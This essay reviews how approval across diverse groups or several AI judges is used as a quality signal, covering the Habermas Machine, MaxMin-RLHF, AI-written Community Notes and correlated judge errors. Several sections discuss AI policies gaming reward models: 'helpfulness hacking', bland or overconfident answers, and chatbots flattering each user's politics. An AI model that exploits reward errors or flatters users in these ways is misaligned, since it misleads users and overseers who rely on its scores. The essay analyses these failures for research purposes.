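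One experiment checked for a simple kind of gaming, in which a system wins approval with pleasant statements that would suit any group. The researchers generated some statements from only three or four of a group's five opinions. People whose opinions they left out agreed with the statements less, by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale, but rated their quality about the same. The statements evidently reflected the particular opinions the system was given.

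This evidence is useful, but the optimisation was mild. The system chose from 16 candidates, whereas Gao and colleagues used up to 60,000 to trace how a proxy fails. Bakker and colleagues also didn't train the model to be accurate, and they warn that a consensus statement could contain false information.

### Replacing scores with votes

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) developed this system into the Habermas Machine. It still predicts how each person would respond to each candidate statement, but it converts the predictions into rankings and simulates an election. The group's members then rank the leading statements themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system drafts revised statements, and the members vote again.

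Rankings avoid having to compare one person's scores with another's. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* points out that rankings also give people less to gain by exaggerating. When scores are averaged, someone can pull a statement's score down a long way by claiming to hate it, while in an election that person has one vote like everyone else.

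But an election does not require approval from every side. If three of five people rank the same statement first, it wins even if the other two reject it. Any extra protection for the minority has to come from the text of the statements. Tessler and colleagues estimated how far each statement leaned towards the minority's opinions, using a model that turns text into numbers. Minority members made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. The minority's criticism seems to have moved the statements towards its opinions.

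To compare the system with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator, with a bonus for writing the statement the group liked most. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and length affected the ratings. When the researchers controlled for length, participants still agreed more with the machine's statements, so the known tendency of reward models to favour long answers doesn't fully explain the result.

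The people whose approval the Habermas Machine was predicting also judged its statements, so a statement that scored well with the reward model but didn't appeal to them would have done badly. This is a better test than scoring the statements with another reward model. But participants could approve of a statement that was wrong, and the Habermas Machine doesn't check facts. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement.

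### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, went further and changed the language model itself through reinforcement learning. They were addressing the problem that a single reward model trained on everyone's choices mostly learns the majority's taste. With two equally large groups of simulated users, such a model predicted one group's choices in the later tests with 70.4% accuracy. When the other group was ten times as large, accuracy fell to 42.0%, which is worse than guessing.

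Their method trains one reward model per group without knowing in advance who belongs to which. It assigns each user to the reward model that best explains that user's choices, retrains each model on its assigned users, and repeats. At every step of reinforcement learning, it then finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy to please that group. In simplified notation, the policy π maximises

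(smallest E[r(g)] across all groups) − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r(g) is the reward model for group g.

MaxMin-RLHF resembles the minimum rule for ranking posts, but it averages over answers before taking the minimum over groups. Suppose half of a policy's answers score 10 with group A and 0 with group B, and the other half do the reverse. Both groups average 5, so this policy scores higher than one whose answers all score 4 with both groups. A rule that took the minimum for each answer would score the second policy higher, 4 to 0. MaxMin-RLHF can therefore treat groups equally overall without producing any answer that both groups approve of, and an answer that exploits one group's reward model can still raise the training reward.

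In the larger experiment, GPT-4 simulated the users, and the model being trained had 7 billion parameters. The table covers one of three pairs of groups and shows how often GPT-4 judged each trained model's answers better than the starting model's.

| Training | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| One reward model, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| One reward model, A twice as large | 57.8% | 44.0% |
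| One reward model, A ten times as large | 55.1% | 45.1% |

The fairest comparison is with the single reward model trained on equal groups, because the users in the MaxMin data were also evenly split. MaxMin's win rate for group B is 8 points higher than that model's. This is weak evidence because, with only 50 test questions, chance alone typically moves each win rate by about 7 points.

The experiment tested fairness, not resistance to gaming. GPT-4 supplied the preferences and judged the answers, so answers that exploited errors in its judgment would have raised both the reward and the measured success. A smaller experiment on film reviews shows how little approval from two groups can require. One group wanted positive reviews and the other wanted short ones. The method produced text that was both, but "Great film!" would also have satisfied both groups.

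### Community feedback as a reward

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, proposed using the Community Notes score to train models that write notes. They call the method reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how various types of contributor would rate a draft. The system would then estimate the note intercept from these predicted ratings and use it as the reward. Human contributors would still rate the finished notes and decide which ones appear. (*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the same name for training on citations, which don't require agreement between opposing groups.)

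Li and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes at X, report no experiment but do discuss the risks. A model trained for rated helpfulness might learn to write notes that are persuasive but inaccurate, which they call "helpfulness hacking". More capable models could also assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim. To help raters, they suggest having one AI criticise each note while another defends it.

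They also expect a model that only maximises the predicted score to settle on a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style, like the columnist who avoids disputed subjects. They suggest giving extra reward for notes with a new style or approach, but that would add another signal to exploit, since odd wording is also new.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) deals with blandness more directly. Its method trains a model to treat left-wing and right-wing topics alike, and a language-model judge scores each answer for political balance. An evasive answer could easily look balanced, so the judge also scores helpfulness. An unhelpful answer gets no reward, however balanced, and fence-sitting gets little. This is a sensible defence against vagueness, but the same judge gives both scores, so an answer that seems more substantial than it is could do well on both.

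### What AI note writers have achieved

X has since put part of the proposal into practice. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026) describes a feature that X presented in February as a way for models to learn continuously from community feedback. According to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), X's Community Writer uses contributors' feedback both in training and as input when it writes. AI writers helped increase the number of notes that X shows publicly by 86.0%, and most of their successful notes were on posts where no person had proposed one.

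Other counts suggest that AI notes do well. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) examined the seven months to March 2026, when 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes. Raters found 18.0% of them helpful, more than double the rate for human notes. R Street reports that among fully reviewed notes, 88.8% of AI notes succeeded, compared with 68.5% of human ones. By May, eight AI contributors were writing 50.3% of all visible notes, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*.

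AI writers may do better partly because they choose easier posts. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) compared one AI writer's notes with human notes on the same posts and found that 18.0% of the human notes became "helpful", against 13.1% of the AI notes. The AI notes arrived later and so collected fewer ratings, which the scoring penalises. But only 1.1% of the AI notes ended up as "not helpful", against 4.1% of the human notes. Of the notes that reached either verdict, about 92% of the AI notes and 81% of the human notes were "helpful".

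More accurate notes would lead to a low rejection rate, but so would blander notes. Ratings cannot show which explanation is right, because the training also rewards them. These figures also don't isolate the effect of training on feedback. The study of X's Community Writer compares it with all other AI writers combined, without adjusting for their running costs or for how many posts each one receives.

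Some AI notes are certainly wrong. Columbia Journalism Review found one that said a September 2025 event took place "after Trump's presidency ended", and another that called the sitting president a private citizen. Raters kept both from appearing. But many people would notice those errors, and helpfulness hacking would produce errors that they miss. To detect those, fact-checkers would have to examine published notes from several stages of training without relying on the ratings.

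### One model predicting several groups

A reward based on predicted approval has a further weakness if one model makes all the predictions, because the same error can affect every group's score. Suppose contributors on each side would give a note an average rating of 0.33. If the sides are at −0.5 and +0.5 and we ignore the penalties, the note's intercept is 0.33, which is below the 0.40 needed for publication. If the model overestimates both sides' ratings by 0.1 because the note is well written, the predicted intercept is 0.43, which is above the threshold. The note's predicted position stays at 0, so it also looks balanced. If the model had made the same error for only one side, the predicted intercept would have been 0.38, still below the threshold.

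Reinforcement learning would then reward whatever produces the overestimate. The Diverse Approval ranking in the browser-extension trial also relied on one model's predictions for both parties, but it only chose among existing posts, whereas a policy can generate new text that exploits the model's errors.

The model's predictions may also be less accurate for some groups than for others. The Knight First Amendment Institute warns that this could happen to people from underrepresented groups or those who write in non-standard English. The approval predicted for these people could plausibly then reflect, in part, what the majority likes. Suppose 80% of a majority and 40% of a minority approve of a statement, but the model estimates the minority's approval at 60%, halfway between the two. Under the minimum rule, the statement then ties with one that 60% of each group actually approves of.

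Training a separate reward model on each group's own ratings, as MaxMin-RLHF does, would help with this second problem if the ratings came from real people. It would help less with faults that the models share because of pretraining. Using models from different companies would only partly solve this, because their errors also overlap heavily.

A more direct check is to ask the groups about the text that the predictions selected. Konya and colleagues did this with the Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. Inferred votes helped to choose promising statements and a language model rewrote them, but the participants then voted on the final wording. Every statement in the final set had the support of at least 84% of participants on each side. The Knight First Amendment Institute's paper also suggests letting people see and correct the model's predictions of their preferences. Both methods can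 reveal that a group doesn't approve of something the model predicted it would, but neither can reveal that a claim is false if all the groups believe it.

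## What must be true of the measurements on each side?

Psychologists faced this problem long before platforms did. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, asked when agreement between two tests shows that both measure the intended trait. If the tests are very similar, agreement shows only that the measurement is reliable, as when someone takes the same test twice. Agreement between tests whose methods are as different as possible is evidence of what Campbell and Fiske called convergent validity.

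The method matters because every score reflects both the trait and the way it was measured. A 1934 study measured schoolchildren's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive in two ways, by classmates' ratings and by a word-association test. Classmates' ratings of different traits had correlations of 0.63 to 0.78, while the two measures of the same trait had correlations of only 0.10 to 0.16. The ratings probably captured little more than a general impression of each child.

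A good measure should also agree less with measures of other things, a property called discriminant validity. A diverse-approval score meant to find accurate posts should correlate more with accuracy than with politeness. Facebook's comment study could not show this because its indicators of quality mostly measured civility.

AI judges can also be reliable without being valid. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 of them. Two, both used in real products, gave nearly the same results when asked again (reliability above 0.95) but were severely biased towards answers in a particular position. Swapping the two answers would reveal such a bias even though repeating the question would not.

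### Independence once quality is known

Statisticians express the requirement that signals share nothing but the trait as conditional independence. Once you know an item's quality, one signal's score tells you nothing more about another's. For J signals with scores s₁ to s_J and an item of quality q,

P(s₁, …, s_J | q) = P(s₁ | q) × … × P(s_J | q)

The scores can still rise and fall together, because good items score high on every signal. The formula requires only that quality fully explain this correlation.

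Suppose two reviewers each approve 80% of good items and 20% of bad ones. If their decisions are independent given an item's quality, both approve 64% of good items and 4% of bad ones, so two approvals multiply the odds that an item is good by 16. If the second reviewer always copies the first, two approvals multiply the odds by only 4, the same as one approval.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who vote in secret and never talk can still make the same mistakes, because they saw the same evidence or learned the same concepts. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, consider conditional independence implausible for AI judges, which share training data, architectures and prompts.

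An analyst can restore independence mathematically by also holding these common causes fixed, but each juror may then be more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose every juror has seen the same forged document. Given the forgery, their votes may be independent, but each juror may have only a 40% chance of being right. A majority of 101 such jurors is right about 2% of the time, and adding more jurors lowers that chance further.

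Claveau and Grenier proved in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* that more varied evidence isn't always stronger either. Suppose an AI judge checks an answer for two rare virtues. Each is present in 30% of good answers and 1% of bad ones, independently of the other. The judge is usually accurate, but there is a 5% chance that it answers yes to everything and a 5% chance that it answers no to everything. One yes multiplies the odds that the answer is good by 5.4. Two yeses multiply them by only 2.6, because the second yes makes it more likely that the judge approves of everything. If a separate judge checked each virtue, and the judges' faults were unrelated, two yeses would multiply the odds by about 29.

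### The assumptions in practice

Treating agreement as evidence of quality depends on six assumptions.

| Assumption | In ranking | In reward models | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The groups or signals are the right ones | The groups reflect the divide that matters for the topic | Different names or prompts mean different faults | Compare their errors on items of known quality |
| They value a common quality | Both sides approve because the item is good | Labellers disagree by mistake, not because they want different things | Ask for reasons, and ask the same people again |
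| Their errors differ | No belief or taste misleads both sides | No shared data or ancestry misleads every model | Count how often all of them fail together |
| Scores are comparable | 70% approval means the same for politics and gardening | A score means the same for every model and task | Test each topic and scale separately |
| Responses are not selected | Raters resemble the people who see the item | Labelled answers resemble those the model will score | Compare with a random sample |
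| The relation survives optimisation | Creators cannot raise approval more easily than quality | Training cannot raise the score more easily than quality | Repeat the checks on optimised items |

### Choosing the groups and signals

Which groups matter depends on the subject. Revel and colleagues contrast a debate about New York City's budget with a post about a basketball game between the Celtics and the Knicks, for which political left and right are irrelevant. Even well-chosen groups can give an odd result. The posts that fans of both teams like might all be about a player who once played for both, while most fans would rather discuss something else.

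Revel and colleagues tested this kind of gap with comments about campus protests. They scored each comment by its lowest approval rate among left, centre and right participants, then chose the eight highest-scoring comments for each question. On average, 15% of participants approved of none of the eight, though some of the votes were inferred. When the selection also had to represent every sufficiently large group whose members approved of the same comment, that share fell to 4%, while the diverse-approval score fell by only about 6%. Measuring approval across three political groups had therefore missed other divisions among the participants. A platform that learns its groups from behaviour also has to detect accounts that only pretend to disagree.

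Developers of reward models can't rely on judges' model names or prompts to tell which judges make similar errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) made ten judges by giving five small language models two styles of prompt each. They predicted that judges from the same model family would make more similar errors. The correlation between judges' errors was 0.08 lower within families than between them on one dataset, and 0.19 higher on another.

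### Different values or different mistakes?

People who compare AI answers often disagree strongly. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 12,000 pairs of answers, each rated by three to five people. In 24% of the pairs, raters disagreed about which answer was better, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference.

Some disagreements between labellers are errors, as when a tired labeller misreads an answer. Others reflect different values, as when one person wants detail and another wants brevity. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) identifies ambiguous text as a third source of disagreement and warns that reducing all of these to a single reward can hide acceptable alternatives. Averaging over more labellers reduces error, but if they want different things, it only gives a more precise estimate of a compromise that may suit nobody.

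People may not have a preference to measure. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a range from stable preferences, through weak ones that depend on context, to answers people give only because someone asked.

Mixing opposed preferences can also make a reward model easier to game. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), reward models trained on such mixtures tended to learn irrelevant cues, such as the format of the text, which a policy can easily exploit. Stating what each comparison was meant to reward helped avoid the problem.

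Separating error from real disagreement is hard. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats logically inconsistent labels as errors and removes them. It keeps cases where annotators agree on which answer is better but grade it differently. This leaves open what to do when people consistently prefer opposite answers. A developer could ask the same people again later, since a disagreement about values should usually outlast one caused by a mistake. Giving them any missing facts would also help, because a disagreement that facts resolve was probably not about values.

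In ranking, it partly helps that the two sides hold different values. When political opponents both approve of a post, shared politics can't be the reason, but the reason may not be quality either. Ovadya and Thorburn note that some people on the left and right may share a prejudice against a disadvantaged minority, so a hostile post about that minority could win approval from both.

Approval is easiest to interpret when there is a fact to get right. Jury theorems apply only to judgements that can be correct or incorrect. A note about whether a photograph is recent can be correct or incorrect, but it is less clear that the judgement that a post is "worth reading" can be. The principle therefore has a firmer basis in Community Notes than in a general feed.

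### Making sure that errors differ

Judges from different companies still share many errors, and choosing the most accurate ones can make this worse. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was 91–93% accurate, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

Errors were much less correlated between leading models and small open ones, with an average correlation of 0.07. But a majority vote of six leading models and five small ones was less accurate than a vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone (91.5% compared with 93.3%).

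An average correlation can also mislead, because a flaw that affects only some of the judges can lower the measured correlation while making the majority's decisions worse. Hossain and colleagues found that no voting rule they tried worked best both for this kind of flaw and for one that most judges share. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to choose the rule. On eight datasets about factual accuracy, this procedure selected a plain majority vote every time, so the trusted examples mainly protected against using an unsuitable rule.

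Statistical methods can discount redundant votes. Balasubramanian and colleagues did this with six AI judges on tasks involving relevance, toxicity and summaries, and did better than standard methods that assume the judges are independent. But if every judge makes the same mistake, the votes alone can't reveal it.

Human raters can provide the outside check. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used human ratings of 300 responses as its main criterion, because AI judges might share biases with the models they were rating.

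### Comparing scores across topics and scales

A score can mean different things on different subjects. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that the same model for predicting survey answers performed differently on topics such as cats and politics. People also almost always answer 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, so a question such as "Is this post worth your time?" does a poor job of separating good posts from excellent ones. YouTube once dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives, from "good" to "absolutely outstanding".

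Translation adds another difficulty, because the same question can get a different spread of answers in another language. Suppose speakers of one language readily give a 5 and speakers of another usually stop at 4. If a platform scores each post by the lower of the two groups' averages, it will nearly always use the second group's, even for posts that both groups like equally.

The performance of AI judges also varies by task. In *Reliability without Validity*, a judge's rank among the 21 could change by up to 14 places between benchmarks. The three leading judges that Hossain and colleagues tested averaged 92% on general comparisons but 71% on a set about safety. A developer who weights judges by their accuracy on one task may therefore give the wrong judges the most influence on another.

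### Who chooses to respond?

Likes, reports and volunteered ratings come from people who chose to respond. Suppose 30% of the people on each side who see a post approve of it. If 10% of those who approve respond, but only 2% of the others do, approval among the respondents is 68% on each side. The post appears to have majority support from both sides, without any fake accounts. Requiring diverse approval can't correct this, because the same distortion affects both groups.

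Cunningham and colleagues report that a small fraction of users often accounts for most engagement, and that some people report or block posts to influence what others see. Engagement can also differ from approval. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of Facebook's rules, even when they later tell the company they dislike the posts.

Asking a random sample of users avoids the problem of volunteers if enough of those asked reply. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe already used surveys about individual posts. Since few people see each survey, platforms train models to predict the missing answers. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions accounted for only about 4% of the variation in actual answers. Such weak predictions can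 still help. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted "worth your time" answers to rank political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

The choice of question can also introduce selection. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. If so, that correlation is weak evidence that either the survey or the other measures are valid.

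Reward models have an advantage here because they score every answer, whereas engagement signals come only from users who choose to react. Selection happens earlier for reward models, when developers decide which comparisons to train on. A common method keeps an example only if enough AI judges agree on it. This removes many random mistakes, but not the ones most judges share.

### Whether the relation survives optimisation

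A reward model's score can pass every check on ordinary items and still fail when a policy writes answers unlike those the model learned from. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this among the main problems with preference data. Ovadya and Thorburn describe a related problem in ranking, where a post may improve relations when one person sees it but not when ten million do.

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a weakness in AI judges that training might exploit. They made small changes to texts and tested how seven judges responded. The judges averaged 0.945 on a measure of ignoring changes that should not matter, but only 0.319 on a measure of responding to changes that should. They usually detected when a claim was changed to cover more cases, but largely missed when a claim was made more definite.

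This blind spot might do little harm in ordinary answers. But if definite claims also sound more helpful, a policy could learn to express more certainty than the evidence supports, and these judges would rarely lower its score for doing so.

### How audiences differ from reward models

Political opponents have separate interests. A Republican who reads a note correcting a Republican politician has a motive to look for mistakes in it, so that reader's approval is informative. Reward models trained on the same comparisons have no such motive, and they share faults because they share data and ancestry. But separate interests also lead people to reject good notes, whereas a reward model doesn't lower an answer's score to hurt its author. A developer can also test a reward model on thousands of items of known quality, which would be impractical with a public audience.

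Creators also search more slowly than a best-of-K search, which can score tens of thousands of answers to one question. Someone who posts three times a day makes about 1,100 attempts a year, and luck and timing affect every result. But millions of creators can copy whatever works, and they understand their audiences well enough to deceive them deliberately. A platform also can't stop creators from experimenting, whereas a developer can stop training when an outside measure falls.

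Audiences can revise their judgement. Readers who find that a site's headlines mislead them can stop approving of its articles, but a fixed reward model gives a trick the same score no matter how often the policy uses it. Developers can retrain the reward model on comparisons of the policy's latest answers, but the policy can exploit the old model until they do.

Revision does not always help, though. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that labellers' standards can drift. In Rentschler and Roberts's first experiment, the evaluator changed along with the policy and still came to accept empty justifications.

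### Biases that human audiences share

Separate interests protect against mistakes that favour one side, but much less against mistakes that come from being human. There is good evidence that people share some of these. Campbell and Fiske cite a 1920 study by the psychologist Edward Thorndike in which ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63. Thorndike thought this was far too high to reflect the qualities themselves and attributed it to a halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality improves the ratings of others.

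People also tend to favour longer text, as they did in the preference data for Reddit summaries and the tests of the Habermas Machine. AI judges aren't necessarily more biased towards length than people are. *Reliability without Validity* found very little of this bias in any of its 21 judges, at least under the one set of instructions it used.

The robotic hand that only appeared to grasp a ball is another example. It fooled people because of what they could see, so recruiting labellers from both political parties would probably not have helped.

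These results show that an impressive manner can raise ratings of other qualities, and a confident tone could plausibly do the same, though the results don't isolate a liking for confident or flattering text. People may resist the influence of tone better when someone draws their attention to it. Chen and colleagues used human annotators to establish which way each change should move a verdict, and required a minimum agreement of 0.75. But someone scrolling through a feed doesn't see a cautious version of each post beside the confident one.

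Flattery is a greater danger for a chatbot than for a feed. A post has the same text for everyone, so one that praises one side's opinions will tend to annoy the other. A chatbot can agree with a left-wing user in one conversation and a right-wing user in the next, and both may approve. A developer who averages approval within each group would see high scores from both, even though neither group had approved of the answers given to the other. Showing the same answers to both groups would expose this, but it would not expose flattery that pleases everyone, such as telling users that they asked an excellent question.
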